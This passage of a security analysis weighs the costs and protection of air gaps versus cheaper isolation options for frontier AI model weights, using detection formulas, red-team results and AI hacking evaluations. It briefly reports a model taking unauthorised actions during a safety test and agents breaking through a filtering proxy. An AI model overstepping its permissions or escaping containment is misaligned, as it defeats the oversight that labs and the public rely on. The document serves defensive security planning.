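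A full SL5 data centre would cost much more. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that building such facilities would take tens of billions of dollars, but doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the chips and power that any large data centre needs. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on government capacity with no SL5 requirement, which suggests that most of the money for SL5 facilities would go on ordinary equipment.

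An isolated network also needs its own computers. The lab can't lend idle chips to customers on the other side of the gap, or borrow more when it is busy. No lab has published how much computing capacity this wastes, but leaving a tenth of a $10 billion cluster idle would waste $1 billion of hardware, several times the cost of the rooms.

Staff have to wait for clearance before they can work inside, and official figures for the wait conflict. For a Top Secret clearance in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gives 227 days, while *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a job board's blog, gives 205. The post also says auditors found 36 of 42 sampled government timing figures inaccurate. For another quarter, ClearanceJobs gives 243 days (20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide). The Performance Accountability Council's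 *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 57 days, but that covers only the investigation.

If 100 new employees each wait 243 days for a government clearance, the lab loses about 67 person-years of work inside the secure rooms, though the employees can do other work in the meantime. Preliminary approval lets most people start sooner, after an average of 23 days for high-risk jobs. Thiergart and colleagues would replace government clearances with the lab's own vetting, which might be quicker, but they leave open whether it is good enough for SL5.

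The lab also has fewer people to choose from. Its staff can't work from home, and Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras, microphones and video calls in the secure areas. Some people need medical devices or assistive technology to do their jobs, and GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that agencies still struggle to allow these in secure rooms. Foreign nationals may be excluded altogether. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A lab that adopted the rules for classified work would face a similar restriction permanently.

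Importing data can take a lot of labour if the automated screening flags much of it. Thiergart and colleagues want people to review either everything the screening quarantines or a sample of it. Suppose a lab imports 10 terabytes of text as two billion documents of five kilobytes each, and a reviewer needs a minute per document. If the screening flags one document in 10,000, the full review takes less than two person-years. If it flags one in 100, the full review takes 167 person-years, and the lab will have to review only a sample.

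Repairs take longer too. Under the SL5 draft, an outside technician needs a constant escort with the highest internal clearance, and someone must log everything the technician does. A $10 billion cluster that lasts four years costs about $285,000 an hour, so two extra hours on a repair that stops a training run would waste about $570,000. A lab can avoid most of these stoppages by keeping spare machines inside.

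### What each option saves and adds

| Option | Air-gap costs it avoids | Costs it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Most secure rooms, vetting and lost remote work | Review queues; rebuilt research tools |
| Administrator workstations and jump servers | Travel to the site for routine administration | A second computer per administrator; waits for approval |
| Remote screens | Travel for researchers; some rebuilding of tools | Screen delay; retyped text |
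| Filtered internet access | Carrying software in by hand | Blocked packages; staff to maintain the allowlist |
| One-way links | Carrying data in, or logs out, by hand | Staff to watch the log network; repeat transfers after errors |
| Output limit | A complete break with users outside | Slow results; compression work |
| Protected hardware | Little by itself | Suitable chips; software that is harder to change |
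| Government cloud region | Building and guarding a data centre | Approvals; missing features |

The enclave probably saves the most. Under RAND's SL3 limits, at most 170 people can get near the weights, and only 50 of them need the isolated room, so the lab could build one room for several million dollars instead of moving 2,000 people into secure offices.

The enclave's main drawback is waiting. SL4 delays sensitive code changes by at least a day, so a bug that takes ten attempts to fix takes at least ten days, even if each attempt takes only an hour. The delay matters much less for a stable service than for research.

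The saving also shrinks if the lab wants to protect its research ideas as strictly as its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, so the lab can't lock them up the way it could a single file. Isolating them would bring most of the researchers back inside the isolated environment.

Remote screens should take relatively little of each researcher's time. A signal takes about 40 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres through fibre and back, and the software adds its own delay. This is tolerable for typing but annoying when rotating a detailed graph. If delays and retyping take 15 minutes a day from each of 100 researchers, the total loss equals about three full-time jobs. That is far cheaper than rebuilding all their tools or making them move near a data centre.

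A filtered connection can waste working time that its price doesn't include. If 1,000 researchers each wait an hour a week for someone to approve a software package, the waiting adds up to 25 full-time jobs. Some of them will start other tasks while they wait, so the lab loses less work than that, but a lab with delays this long should still hire more reviewers.

Equipment for one-way links is cheap, but staffing them costs more. Keeping one person at the log network around the clock takes at least five employees, allowing for holidays and sick leave. Workstations are also cheap. Buying 500 at $2,000 each costs $1 million.

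An output limit barely delays a researcher who wants a few test scores, but at RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, a 100-megabyte file of raw data takes more than ten days to leave the enclave. Analyzing the data inside the enclave avoids the wait but requires reviewing more software. For a public service, the cost is the engineering needed to compress answers reliably, and no company has published a figure for it.

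Protected hardware still needs secure rooms as long as its makers exclude physical attacks from what it defends against. A government region avoids construction, but working in it can be slow. The US official said a 20-minute task took four hours on government systems, 12 times as long. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that blocked tools can slow work far more than screen delay does.

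### What AI agents change

According to Nevo, Google and Microsoft said in 2025 that AI wrote up to 30% of their code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so working on an isolated network without good agents would be a much bigger handicap than it was when people wrote all the code.

Some restrictions hold back agents more than people, because agents constantly request packages and web pages and work quickly. The attacker that broke into Hugging Face in July took nearly three actions a minute. An agent working at that speed could take about 4,000 actions in the time lost to a one-day approval delay.

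Human review is an even tighter limit. If agents propose 1,000 sensitive changes a day and two people spend half an hour on each, the lab needs 125 full-time reviewers. Other models could do the reviewing, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code specifically to fool AI reviewers. Under the SL5 draft, only code that agents run on confined machines outside the weight enclaves can skip full human review.

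In other ways, agents make isolation less of a burden. An agent inside doesn't commute or need a government clearance, and it can work through the night. It can also read far more data than a person could take out. Interpretability researchers may produce terabytes of records from a short test, and an agent inside could analyse them and send out a page of findings. An output limit would then hinder that research much less.

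The SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding in weight enclaves would currently stop an agent from writing a program there and running it straight away. RAND's isolated room would allow this. The lab would have to treat the agent as a possible insider, but an agent on a network with no outside connection is much less dangerous than one on a network whose package server can reach the internet.

Agents reduce the time and money lost to isolation on long, self-contained jobs, but increase the loss on work that depends on new software or human approval. Labs that stock an isolated network with packages, documentation and strong models in advance should lose much less than labs that only disconnect the network.

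### The six-week delay at Anthropic

Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, which is the clearest public example of a lab giving up time for security. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as one of several voluntary steps. As quoted by StanislavKrym, he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

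The effect on AI progress may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

In the same modelling, a 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress. That is a longer delay to automation than a single six-week delay to pretraining would cause. Isolation also causes repeated delays, because review queues and blocked tools slow research every day. If they slowed it by 12% for a year, the lab would lose about six weeks of research.

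Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the delay improved security, because the time was for both securing the weights and aligning the model, and the company hasn't published how it divided the work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post said Anthropic is also giving up capabilities work by moving researchers to safety.

Investors didn't seem worried about the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters. This is weak evidence, since the essay contained other news and the shares had fallen the week before.

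Labs have also lost time because containment failed. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Better isolation might have prevented some of this delay.

### Do rivals gain more than thieves would?

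A lab that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to competitors that don't. Nevo argues that a company that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage unless other leading companies do the same, and that companies underinvest because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model. Amodei argues against pausing AI development on geopolitical grounds, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

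Stolen weights can give a rival the lead without any of the work. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a theft wiped out that whole lead, a delay that actually set the lab back six weeks would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of theft by about 12 to 23 percentage points, which is a large reduction to expect from six weeks' work. If the actual setback is two or three days, the delay needs to cut the chance by less than two points, which seems achievable.

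These calculations are rough. A thief who lacks the chips and know-how to build the next model may soon fall behind again, so the lab would lose less than its whole lead. But better security also protects later models, and a stolen model can harm people outside the race. The delay seems worthwhile on the AI Futures Project's estimate, but doubtful if the lab really falls six weeks behind.

Competitors would gain less if every US lab had to meet the same standard, which is partly why Amodei wants legislation. He also argues that companies copy responsible practices when those practices help a rival recruit. Anthropic has accepted larger commercial losses before. Amodei told CFR that the company held back the first Claude for roughly six months, with "real commercial consequences".

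Nevo's cheaper proposal is to develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them, which needn't slow research. Vetting is a good place to start because a new Top Secret clearance takes about seven or eight months, and the SL5 task force wants labs to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. If private vetting is as slow, a lab that doesn't start it until after the decision will miss that target.

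## How much of an air gap's protection does each option keep?

A small enclave with a hardware cap on its output keeps most of an air gap's protection against remote theft, as long as the model is large and few people use it. Internet filters and software gateways keep much less. Nobody can give reliable percentages, because nobody has run the same attack on labs with and without an air gap. Analysts can still make rough estimates by multiplying the probabilities of each step in a theft, asking experts, or comparing how long a theft takes with how long it takes to detect.

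### Multiplying the chances of each step

A thief has to get in, reach the weights and carry them out, so the simplest estimate is:

chance of theft = chance of getting in × chance of then reaching the weights × chance of then carrying them out

Suppose a remote attacker makes one attempt on each of four networks. These chances are all invented for illustration:

- An ordinary connected network: 50% × 40% × 50% = 10%
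- The same network with a filter on outgoing traffic: 50% × 40% × 40% = 8%
- An enclave with a hardware output cap: 50% × 20% × 5% = 0.5%
- An air gap: 5% × 40% × 5% = 0.1%

The share of protection an option keeps is the risk it removes divided by the risk an air gap removes. The air gap removes 9.9 percentage points and the enclave removes 9.5, so the enclave keeps 96% of the protection. The filter keeps about 20%. But the enclave leaves five times as much risk as the air gap. Both comparisons of the enclave with the air gap are accurate, but the first makes the enclave look better.

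RAND points out that if many similar attacks are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance for any single attack. After 20 independent attempts, the chance of theft is 88% for the ordinary network, 81% for the filtered one, 10% for the enclave and 2% for the air gap. The filter then keeps only 8% of the air gap's protection, because at least one of many attempts is likely to get past a weak barrier.

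The estimate looks very different for insiders who work with the weights, because they skip the first two steps and can carry the weights out on a drive instead of sending them over a slow cable. Against them, an enclave and an air gap offer about the same protection if both have the same guards and searches.

Multiplying also tends to overstate an air gap's protection. An attacker skilled enough to cross one is probably better than average at the next two steps, so 40% and 5% are too low for that attacker.

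### Asking experts

RAND scored how feasible each of its 38 attack methods is for each of its five attacker tiers, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It built the scores like this:

1. RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the others came from government security, the security industry or independent AI work.
2. The experts estimated the scores. RAND then showed them tentative results, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person.
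3. RAND settled on a rounded "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave only ranges or comments. It threw out claims that known attacks contradicted.

Each score describes one operation by the most capable attacker in the tier against an average technology company with SL1 security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong.

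RAND then assigned each defence against a particular method to the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that method. Eight methods are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a lab that wants to stop states has to defend against those eight as well.

This approach is useful for sorting defences by attacker, but it doesn't measure how much of an air gap's protection a cheaper option keeps. The scores rate attacks, not defences, and a score of 4 doesn't mean twice the chance that a score of 2 does. RAND also found that its experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which measures provide most of the protection. A lab needs to know the latter to choose between an air gap and something cheaper.

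As with the security levels, the experts agreed much more about the lower tiers, so those scores are more trustworthy. RAND also warned that the scores may understate the threat. States can reuse attack tools they have already paid for, so each extra operation costs them far less than the price of developing the tools would suggest.

Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study of research secrets rated spying through people, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible for every tier of attacker, including the weakest, OC1. Getting an employee to carry out a drive full of weights is harder than getting them to describe an idea. But if even a weak attacker can find a willing employee, any network boundary, however good, leaves that route open.

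### Comparing the theft with the alarm

Output limits make a theft slower, which helps only if someone notices it in time. Brown and colleagues put this into a formula:

chance of success = (1 − p)^T

Here p is the chance that the defender detects the thief on any given day, and T is the number of days the theft takes. The thief has to go undetected on all T days.

If p is 2% and copying the weights takes 200 days, the thief's chance of success is 0.98^200, or about 2%. Compressing the weights 16-fold, roughly the compression Brown and colleagues claimed for a small model, would cut the copying time to 12.5 days and raise the chance of success to about 78%.

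The result depends heavily on p, the daily chance of detection, which is the input outsiders know least about. Brown and colleagues assumed 0.1% because they expected attackers to adjust their activity to stay inconspicuous, and they called the value "highly situational". At 0.1%, the thief succeeds 82% of the time without compression and 99% of the time with it. A cap that stretches a theft to 200 days therefore gives little protection to a lab that hardly ever notices intruders.

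A lab can also turn the formula around and ask how alert it has to be. To catch nine thieves out of ten, it needs a daily detection chance of:

- 0.3% if the theft takes two years
- 1.1% if it takes 200 days
- 17% if it takes 12.5 days
- 90% if it takes one day

Even a mediocre security team will probably catch the thief if the cap is very tight, but a loose cap requires a team that almost never misses anything.

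The formula treats each day as an independent chance to catch the thief, which is unrealistic. Security tools check for the same signs every day, so a theft they miss on Monday they will probably miss on Tuesday too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the lab's tools can't detect this kind of theft at all, and a 50% chance that they can, with a 4% chance of catching it each day. The average chance of detection is still 2% a day, but the 200-day theft now succeeds about half the time instead of 2% of the time.

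The thief's behaviour also changes p. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the extra risk of detection from heavier activity. If that risk rises in proportion to the traffic, halving the speed of the theft halves p and doubles T, so the thief gains almost nothing by going slower. But if the alarm triggers only above some threshold, the thief can keep traffic just below it, and p may stay close to zero throughout the theft.

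The value of p probably also varies between parts of a lab. Brown and colleagues note that inference servers do a single predictable job, which makes strange traffic easier to spot than on an office network. But the servers' workload varies a lot, and an intruder can hide in that variation.

An alarm also has to lead to action. The formula would have counted OpenAI's June alert as catching the thief, even though the test continued after the alert.

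### Layers that fail together

In addition to specific measures, RAND requires two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It defines these as layers "believed to remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined". Testers should attack each layer separately, and the lab should treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system, even if the others would have stopped the thief. The extra layers are meant to stop attackers who have a stock of unknown software flaws and may use several at once.

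If each layer has a 10% chance of failing and the layers fail independently, two fail together 1% of the time, four fail together 0.01% of the time, and eight fail together once in 100 million attempts. The last figure is too low to be credible.

If there is also a 1% chance that a single shared fault defeats every layer at once, the chance of total failure is about 2% with two layers and about 1% with either four or eight. In this example, a lab with four layers would gain almost nothing from adding four more and would do better to look for the shared fault.

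Three kinds of shared fault matter most for the options in this field:

- **Login systems.** If one service decides who may use the jump server, who may approve code changes and who may open the data centre door, an attacker who controls that service controls all three.
- **Software.** A proxy and a gateway from different makers may run on the same operating system or include the same code library, so one flaw can open both.
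- **Administrators.** If the same few people look after every layer, a thief needs to bribe or impersonate only one of them.

If a lab uses one AI model to review code changes, screen incoming data and watch for intruders, anything that fools the model in one of these tasks may also fool it in the others.

An air gap is at most one layer under RAND's definition, and some forms of partial isolation can supply others. A slow cable, locked hardware and searches at the door work well together because they depend on different equipment and mostly on different people. A proxy, a jump server and a virtual desktop gateway are a weaker combination because all three are software on ordinary servers and often rely on the same login service. RAND leaves the choice of layers to the lab's security team, but naming eight that satisfy the definition is hard.

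### What red teams found

Red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission, provide some of the best public evidence on how defences perform. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes accounts of some of its red-team exercises.

In 2022 a CISA team attacked a large critical infrastructure organisation, at its request, to test its security. CISA (2023) describes that security as mature, but the team got lasting access to the network, moved between several distant sites and reached systems next to the most sensitive ones. According to CISA, the organisation never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. Prompts for a second login factor kept the team out of one sensitive system, and the team ran out of time before it could break into another.

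In early 2023 CISA ran a longer exercise at a civilian federal agency, simulating a state attack without warning the agency. Nobody noticed for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency* lists insufficient separation between parts of the network among the weaknesses.

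These results give a rough check on p, the daily chance of detection. If p had been 2%, the team would have had only about a 5% chance of staying hidden for 150 days. At 0.5% that chance is 47%, and at 0.1% it is 86%. So 2% looks too optimistic for that agency. A frontier lab ought to do better, since the agency's security was poor in several respects and sending out terabytes is much more noticeable than lurking, although the organisation with mature security didn't notice its intruders either.

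CISA (2024) reports a third exercise, in which its team took over a domain controller, a server that checks logins and permissions across a network, at another critical infrastructure organisation. The team also compromised a dashboard for the organisation's industrial equipment. Someone who controls the domain controller can often pass as a legitimate user on every system that relies on it, so layers of protection that share one can fail together. A lab should therefore give the enclave its own login system, separate from the one its office staff use.

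The most encouraging detail in these accounts is that the second login factor in the 2022 exercise held against a team that could already move freely through the network and that nobody was looking for. This supports spending money on strong logins at the enclave's boundary, even if the lab doubts it can detect intruders.

Three exercises are a small, non-random sample. CISA chooses which accounts to publish, and organisations that ask for a test may differ from those that don't. AI labs publish much less.

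### Two AI models against a hardened network

Red teams need skilled people, who are scarce and expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has shown that AI can do some of the same work cheaply. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

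Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, this one contained no deliberate weak route for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that NCSC reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs would be surprising if its true success rate were below about 78%.

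The test was easier than a real theft in several ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated security controls but no security team to respond to alarms. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if someone had already broken in for them. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

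AISI started the models with a foothold and no internet access, so it mostly measured the middle step of a theft, moving from one compromised machine to the valuable ones. An air gap offers almost no protection at that step. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well an air gap keeps attackers out, and none about whether a thief could get two terabytes through a slow cable.

Options that use software to block an intruder from the weights, such as enclaves with ordinary firewalls, jump servers and virtual desktop gateways, keep the least of an air gap's protection. The July escape showed that agents can break through a filtering proxy. Data diodes and capped cables keep much more of the protection, because an intruder can't change their physical limits with software.

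Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved only 30% of those rated "Medium", so the ratings don't reliably show how difficult a challenge is for a model. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Well-hardened products can still withstand attacks, though the comparison didn't include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

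A faster intrusion also gives defenders less time to detect it. To catch nine out of ten intrusions that take 15.4 hours, a security team would need about a 14% chance of detecting the intruder in each hour, including at night. AISI's test can't show whether the models would have set off alarms that a real team would have acted on. An agent that tries thousands of things quickly may well set off more alarms than a patient human.

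A median cost of $168 is well within the $1,000 budget that RAND gives to OC1, the weakest attacker tier. For now, an amateur would also have to get around OpenAI's safeguards, since only vetted security users get the more permissive version. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI estimates such models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. AISI cautions that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If the lag holds, amateurs could have similar tools by the middle of 2027.

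### The options compared

In the table, "measured" means observed in a test or a real incident, "argued" means inferred from how the option works, and "judged" means an informed opinion. The tiers apply only if the lab sets up the option properly and has no forgotten route around it.

| Option | Theft step it mainly blocks | Attackers it plausibly stops | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full air gap, for comparison | Getting in and carrying out (argued) | Most outsiders up to OC3; slows OC4 (judged) | Staff carry infected USB drives across (measured) |
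| Enclave with software boundaries | Reaching the weights (argued) | OC1, OC2 and many outside groups in OC3 (judged) | A trusted connection or shared login leads inside (measured) |
| Administrator workstations and jump server | Getting in and reaching the weights (argued) | OC1, OC2 and most outside groups in OC3 (judged) | A stolen login works from another computer (measured) |
| Remote screen | Carrying out (argued) | Up to OC3 for weights; few for short secrets (judged) | Somebody photographs the screen (measured) |
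| Filtered internet access | Carrying out (argued) | OC1 and OC2 (judged) | Attackers take over the proxy or use an approved site (measured) |
| Inward one-way link | Carrying out (argued) | Most remote attackers up to OC4 (judged) | A second cable or a portable drive bypasses it (argued) |
| Hardware output limit, few users | Carrying out (argued) | Most remote attackers up to OC4 (judged) | An insider takes a drive out of the building (argued) |
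| Output limit on a busy public service | Carrying out, partly (argued) | OC1 and OC2; buys time against the rest (judged) | Compressed weights get out before anyone reacts (argued) |
| Protected area of the chip | Reaching readable weights (argued) | Most OC3 groups without physical access (judged) | Somebody tampers with the machine (measured, in laboratories) |
| Government cloud region | Getting in (argued) | No more than the customer's own controls would (judged) | The customer's settings or the provider's staff leave a way in (argued) |

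Every entry about attackers is a judgment, because nobody has published a trial of any of these options against a real OC4 group. The evidence for the failures is stronger, but most of it comes from incidents or tests that didn't involve model weights.

The inward link and the hardware output limit keep more of an air gap's protection for weights than the other options, because they make it nearly as hard as an air gap does to move terabytes out over the network. They are much worse at keeping attackers from getting in and doing damage.

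The filter and the government region keep the least of an air gap's protection on their own. The administrator controls are still worth having because they address stolen logins, which an enclave's slow cable doesn't. Protected chips are also a good addition because they cover the one step where an air gap does almost nothing. A lab that uses them well could therefore be safer at that step than one with only an air gap.

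Each option also protects only the copy of the weights it is applied to. Suppose a model is one terabyte and a thief has a 2% chance of being caught each day. A thief who needs two years to steal the training copy through an SL4 cable has practically no chance of succeeding. But if the lab also serves the model to the public, sends out a terabyte of text a day and checks its answers for hidden data, a thief who hides the weights in those answers needs about 20 days and succeeds roughly two times in three. A thief would therefore target the public-serving copy instead of the training copy.
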